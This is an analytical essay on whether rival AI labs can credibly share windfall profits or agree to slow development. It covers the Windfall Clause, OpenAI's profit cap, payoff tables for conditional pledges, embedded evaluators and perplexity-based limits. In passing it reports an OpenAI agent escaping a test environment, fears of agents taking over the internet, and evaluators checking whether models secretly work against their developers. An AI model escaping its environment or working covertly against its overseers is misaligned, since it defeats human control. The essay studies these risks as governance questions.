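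Enforcement is a more serious problem. A company that earned 2 per cent of world output would be one of the most powerful organisations on Earth. It could outspend anyone who sued it, and perhaps bribe or threaten officials. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested choosing courts with wide reach, making the company pay its opponents' legal fees, and giving the recipients access to any AI that would help the company in court. Such terms could make a lawsuit fairer, but they would do little if the company ignored the verdict. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause can't guarantee that the rule of law will survive.

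Directors might also worry that giving away so much money would breach their duty to the company. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, charitable gifts must be reasonable, and courts have used the tax deduction limit of 10 per cent of taxable income as a guide. The $209 billion payment in the table is slightly above that limit. O'Keefe and colleagues replied that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost at signing. They compared it with the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at about $100 million. The options later earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax, but that did not make them excessive when Facebook granted them.

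This defence works well for a lab that signs early, but less well for one that already expects enormous profits. A shareholder could also sue when the payments fall due, though O'Keefe and colleagues thought a court would be very unlikely to block the payments, because doing so would harm innocent recipients.

The most worrying objection for the race between labs is that investors may prefer companies that have not signed, which would shift money from careful labs to their rivals. The report suggests paying recipients in shares and letting the company sell new investors shares with first claim on its profits. This would make raising money easier, but the recipients could end up with less. O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that the clause might not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably created perverse incentives.

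Someone would also have to decide how to spend the money. The report suggests elected decision-makers, a role for international organisations, or a right for ordinary people to challenge spending in court. It would give the companies some influence to make them more willing to sign, although this would weaken the public's claim to control the money.

A tax would let elected governments decide how to distribute the profits. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents the clause as a middle way, given concern that taxes may not be enough if a few labs monopolise the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues agreed that taxes are often more legitimate, but argued that a national tax mainly benefits the country that collects it, which would probably be a rich one. They were open to replacing the clause with a well-designed global tax.

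No leading lab appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. The report sketched the clause for discussion, so a willing lab would still have needed a finished contract and an organisation to receive the money. O'Keefe and colleagues were themselves "not very confident" that companies should adopt the idea.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI had made a related promise in March 2019. When its non-profit created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, it limited how much each investor could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. If a $10 million investment would otherwise have paid $1.5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the non-profit the other $500 million.

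OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create far more value than it owed its investors and employees. Willison quotes a 2023 joke by the financial columnist Matt Levine in which OpenAI builds a benign superintelligence, pays its investors their capped returns, says "bye" and goes back to working for humanity.

The cap limited what each investor could earn over time, whereas a Windfall Clause depended on the size of the company's profits relative to the world economy. The cap took nothing from investors until they reached the limit, so it did not weaken their wish to win the race. It gave a rival reason to value OpenAI's victory more highly only if the rival trusted OpenAI's non-profit to spend the excess well. The cap was also easier to remove, because only the non-profit that controlled OpenAI was entitled to the excess. If OpenAI had signed a Windfall Clause with an outside trust,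 the trust would have had the right to object.

OpenAI abolished the cap in the restructuring of October 2025. Investors and employees now hold ordinary shares, with no limit on their returns, and the non-profit received its 26 per cent stake. The change helps the non-profit if OpenAI is moderately successful, but costs it most of the money in the extreme case for which OpenAI had designed the cap. Suppose the limits for investors and employees had totalled $1 trillion under the old arrangement, and that they were paid first. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the non-profit would have received nothing under the cap, whereas its 26 per cent stake would give it $260 billion. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the non-profit would have received $4 trillion under the cap, but its stake would give it $1.3 trillion, not counting the additional shares it may receive.

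In a May 2025 letter to employees, Sam Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but not now that there were many good AGI companies. This is the most direct statement from any lab that a mechanism had to be dropped because competitors had multiplied. The reasoning has some logic, since competition should make enormous profits less likely. But if such profits were unlikely, the cap would rarely have taken anything from investors, and they would have had little reason to want it removed.

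Investors wanted OpenAI to restructure. That spring the Japanese company SoftBank had agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete the change by the end of the year. Growing competition may have made the cap on profits look unnecessary, but it also meant OpenAI needed more money, and the investors able to provide it could ask for ordinary shares.

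## Promises to slow down if competitors do the same

In a 2022 interview for DeepMind's own podcast, Demis Hassabis said he expected a grey zone before AGI in which AI systems would begin to seem "interesting and strange". A system might come up with "a truly original idea", such as a scientific theory that held up, or choose its own problem to solve. At that point, he thought, it might be best to pause work on performance and study the systems in detail, perhaps even to "prove things mathematically" about their limits. He wanted the world's best scientists to put their other work aside and help, and gave the mathematician Terence Tao as an example. Unlike sharing profits or safety tests, such a pause would directly slow development.

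It is unclear whether Hassabis meant that DeepMind would pause alone or that every leading developer would. If DeepMind were far ahead, it could have paused alone for a while without losing its lead, but if it had close competitors, it would have needed them to agree. Either way, he needed Google's consent.

His grey zone may already have begun. In May 2026 he told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now thought 2029 was possible. OpenAI says its models have solved open problems in mathematics, which is close to the first of his signs. Google does not appear to have paused. It released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted news article.

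### DeepMind's ethics board

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, it agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of the technology (*Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, Guardian, 2017). A board with real power over Google could have given Hassabis a way to pause at least one lab.

The Guardian asked both companies about the board several times and got one answer on the record. In January 2016, its reporter asked Hassabis whether he would make anything about the board public, and he replied, "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," according to *deep mind* (2018), a blog post that reprints the article. DeepMind would not say who the members were or what they discussed.

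Futurism's *Internal Safeguards*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine 1843, reports that Hassabis and his original team, not Google, controlled the board. On paper, that would have made the board much stronger than an ordinary advisory panel. But the founders would have had to enforce their rights against Google, which paid DeepMind's staff and owned its computers.

DeepMind also spent years negotiating for more independence from Google. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over, and that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses, according to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). The Verge identified this board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council and noted that the original report did not mention what happened to the older board. A DeepMind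 spokesperson told The Verge that the lab still had "operational autonomy".

There is no public evidence that the original board stopped or delayed anything. More than a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, Google had settled who would review DeepMind's work, so the later growth in competition can't explain the outcome. Competition did matter afterwards, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023 to speed up its response to ChatGPT. The merger made a pause by Hassabis's part of the company even harder to imagine.

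### Why a promise alone is not enough

If a lab would lose too much by pausing alone, it can make a conditional pledge to hold back only if its competitors do too. The table gives invented payoffs for two labs, Alder and Birch, that both want to avoid a disaster. The first number in each cell is Alder's payoff and the second is Birch's.

| | Birch slows down | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
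| Alder races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, each do best if both slow down (a payoff of 4) and worst if they slow down alone (0). Racing is worth 3 to a lab if the other slows down and 2 if both race. If Alder thinks Birch will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p to Alder and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Alder should therefore slow down only if p is above two-thirds.

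Birch could promise to slow down, but this should hardly change Alder's estimate, because Birch would make the same promise whether or not it meant to keep it. Either way, Birch does better if Alder slows down. It gets 4 instead of 0 if it keeps the promise, and 3 instead of 2 if it secretly races.

Suppose the slowdown is to last six months, inspectors catch any cheating after one month, and the other lab then starts racing again. If Birch cheats, Alder spends one month at 0 and five at 2, an average of about 1.7, while Birch averages about 2.2. Slowing down is now the better choice for Alder if p is above about 15 per cent. Inspection reduces Alder's loss if it trusts a rival that cheats, and removes most of what Birch could gain by cheating.

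Inspection matters even more if a lab would rather race alone than have both labs slow down. If the payoff for racing alone is 5 instead of 3, then without inspection Birch should break its promise even if it is certain that Alder will keep its own. But if inspectors take a month to detect cheating, Birch would average only 2.5 by cheating, compared with 4 for keeping the agreement. Birch gains from cheating only if it goes unnoticed for more than four of the six months.

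More labs make this harder, though inspection still helps. Suppose there are five labs, and one cheat is enough to spoil the slowdown for everyone. With the payoffs in the table and no inspection, Alder would have to be about 90 per cent sure that each of its four rivals would keep its promise, compared with about 63 per cent if inspectors caught cheating after a month.

A working agreement also needs a trigger for starting the slowdown and a measure of progress for judging whether a lab has broken it. The response to cheating has to be quick enough to deter it without being too easy to set off. If the agreement ends at the first alarm, and inspectors raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of months, it has a 54 per cent chance of lasting a year even if every lab complies.

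An early public proposal from a leading lab was OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), which suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how much the most capable systems could improve each year. An international authority, similar to the agency that inspects nuclear sites, would back the limit with inspections and audits, and could track computing power and energy use. OpenAI gave no figure for the yearly limit and did not explain how to measure improvement. It suggested that companies start by voluntarily adopting parts of what the authority might later require.

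### What safety policies allow when a rival is careless

The leading labs then wrote safety policies, which had to address what a lab should do if a competitor ignored the danger. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

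OpenAI reasoned that if anyone can already use a rival's model to help make a weapon, strict safeguards on its own model prevent less harm and drive away customers. The requirement that OpenAI's safeguards stay stricter than the rival's is meant to prevent a race to the bottom.

That requirement may not be enough. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100, that Alder and Birch are both at 80, and that a third lab, Cedar, releases a dangerous model at 30. Alder could drop to 40 and Birch could then do the same. Cedar's release would have led both labs to lower their safeguards by 40 points, even though each kept its promise to stay more careful than Cedar. OpenAI's test of overall risk should prevent this if applied strictly, but OpenAI itself judges the risk.

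Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if a careful lab stops while others carry on, the less careful ones set the pace of development and the world may end up less safe.

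The argument is reasonable up to a point, and a lab that admits it won't stop alone is more honest than one that makes a promise it expects to break. But the new condition calls for restraint when a lab is well ahead and has the least to lose by slowing down, not in the close races that were most dangerous in the 2013 model. Anthropic's chief executive says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition may seldom apply.

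Anthropic also argues that it can improve the whole field by staying near the front, because rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disputes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic leads others to race by racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that this is not worth it if even Anthropic's best practices are inadequate. Both effects could be real, and nobody has measured which is larger.

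### Calls for a slower pace in 2026

In July 2026, 1,134 people working at OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs signed a call for action that became known as the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They could press their employers but not commit them to anything.

Two months later, Dario Amodei took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because labs were using AI to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that a more capable group of agents that behaved no better might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

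Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading lab would let outside evaluators work inside it with access much like an employee's. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else. He wrote that some forms of the second would need government support, partly because competition law is an obstacle.

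Amodei asked in 2026 and not earlier because he thought the models of 2023 were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study, so a pause then would have made little sense. By 2026, he believed that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if labs used the time well. Hassabis had similarly argued for waiting until systems were strange enough to be worth examining.

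Altman agreed on 12 September that the field needed pacing and pledged that OpenAI would adopt evaluators with the same kind of access. Musk wrote only that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither had endorsed the whole plan. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. So the heads of four competing labs had publicly favoured a slower pace, but only two had promised specific measures.

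Later that month the five leading American developers and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, outside audits and a board committee to oversee safety. None of these measures limits how fast a lab may advance, but if labs later agreed on a limit, an outside auditor could help check that they kept to it. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

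### Evaluators inside the labs

Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. The non-profit METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work, according to the AP report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, carried by WPXI.

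A pacing agreement would need information like METR's estimate, and Anthropic let outsiders publish it even though it was unflattering for a company calling for a slowdown. A rival could take the estimate as proof that outsiders can see what happens inside Anthropic, or as a reason to speed up its own work.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with four organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each would do:

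- Apollo Research examines whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire analyses models while OpenAI is training them.
- METR assesses alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce looks for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.

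The assessors can see some internal models, source code and training data, but several researchers thought OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had narrow assignments and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the four can read the staff's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

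OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work existed yet, that it expected to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called the four organisations good choices and welcomed the fact that the work was happening at all. It also noted that OpenAI had presented the programme as a way to meet the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger promise, and expressed hope that the programme was a first step and not a retreat.

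For a pledge to slow down, the programme's length and subject probably matter more than the missing messages. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, and inspectors who leave in January can't tell a competitor in March whether OpenAI is keeping to an agreed pace. None of the four assignments is mainly about how fast OpenAI is advancing. They could show whether OpenAI's safety tests are good, which is useful, but a rival that has slowed down also wants to know whether OpenAI has slowed down.

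### A number for the limit

Such a check needs a measure that is comparable across labs. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to pass certain limits until they reached a "concrete milestone" in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes as it works.

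Pachocki also published scores for OpenAI's models, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main data set, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A newer model began solving open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, and OpenAI expects further major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

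These figures are logarithms of perplexity. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its score for each token is −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and its overall score is the average over all tokens. A score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37 per cent for the right token, 0.76 to 47 per cent, and 0.69 to about 50 per cent.

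About ten percentage points separate GPT-3.5 from a model that solves open problems, so small differences in measurement could decide whether a lab has passed a limit. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objected that the score depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Two models might predict the same passage equally well, each with a total score of 75. If Alder's model divides the passage into 100 tokens and Birch's into 120, their average scores per token are 0.75 and 0.63, and a limit of 0.70 would stop Birch but allow Alder to continue.

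Labs could fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens. They would also need a common set of test passages that no lab had trained on. OpenAI's figures come from its own private code, so outsiders can't reproduce them.

A more serious problem is that a model can become more capable without a better score, for example by reasoning step by step before it answers. Pachocki acknowledged this himself. If labs agreed to limit only perplexity, they would have a strong incentive to work on reasoning methods instead, and they could race as hard as before without breaking the agreement. O'Shei would rather test what models do in isolated environments, since perplexity doesn't show how an agent will behave with access to other software. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations, but these bring back the disagreements that a single number was supposed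 to avoid.

Altman and Brockman repeated the proposal in their essay of 30 November and added that the conditions for passing the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not propose a level for the first limit, name anyone to check it, or describe what would happen to a lab that broke it. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) made a similar point about the milestone. No other developer had publicly agreed to the limits by the end of November, so OpenAI had carried out only one part of the proposal, publishing its scores. This put it at some disadvantage, because competitors can now judge its position better.

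### Labs that slowed down alone

The labs that slowed down in 2026 did so without relying on promises from competitors. OpenAI paused in September after one of its agents escaped from a test environment. On 30 November, the same day as OpenAI's essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory.

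Anthropic also bars any newly trained model that advances the frontier from helping with research on its successors for 14 days, except for safety work. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it keeps each generation of AI from immediately speeding up the next. An inspector could check such a rule with little more than dates and the lab's computer records, which makes it a better basis for a mutual promise than perplexity. But labs would have to agree on which models count as advancing the frontier, and a lab could avoid the wait by making many small improvements to an old model.

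Six weeks is a substantial delay if rivals are only a few months behind. But outsiders have only Anthropic's account of why the training started late, and a company could describe an ordinary delay as caution. Anthropic's investors did not seem to mind. The company had raised $81 billion in a stock market listing on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. A one-day rise may have had other causes, but it is slight evidence against the view that shareholders will always punish a lab for slowing down.

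These delays fit the payoff table only if the labs valued their own safety more than the table assumes, or if neither expected to lose much in a few weeks. Neither lab has shown that it would hold back for a year while others carried on. Distrust may also keep them from agreeing to a longer delay. The Financial Times column *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (Murgia, 2026) traces the race towards ever more powerful models to the "deep schism" between OpenAI and Anthropic. So the two companies that have done most to propose a slower pace also have the rivalry that makes it hardest to arrange.

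### Those who reject a slowdown

Some opponents distrust whoever would enforce a slowdown. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's second essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He argued that Amodei had written at length about how to control AI but had not explained how to control the officials who would have the power to stop it. Le Pogam also thought that the largest labs, which can afford many lawyers, would end up writing the rules and shutting out newcomers.

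The complaint about newcomers applies less to a rule covering only the most advanced models, which small companies don't train, than to standards that the leading labs write themselves. His worry about officials is hard to answer, because an agreement that no one can enforce is the unverified promise in the table.

Trump refused to support a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports. If Trump is right, being ahead is worth more than shared restraint, as in the version of the table where racing alone scores 5. An agreement could still work then, but only with inspectors both sides trusted. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, opposed Amodei's proposal for nearly the opposite reason, calling it an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

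The Chinese objection has some basis in the plan. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its controls on exports to China. A Chinese lab that joined would be helping to preserve the American lead, so it would have to care a great deal about the shared danger to take part.

Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. He believes that people can build AI safely, that its benefits are too great to give up, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. But he estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months at most. If American labs slowed down to gain the extra year or two he hopes for and Chinese labs did not, China would catch up before that time was over.
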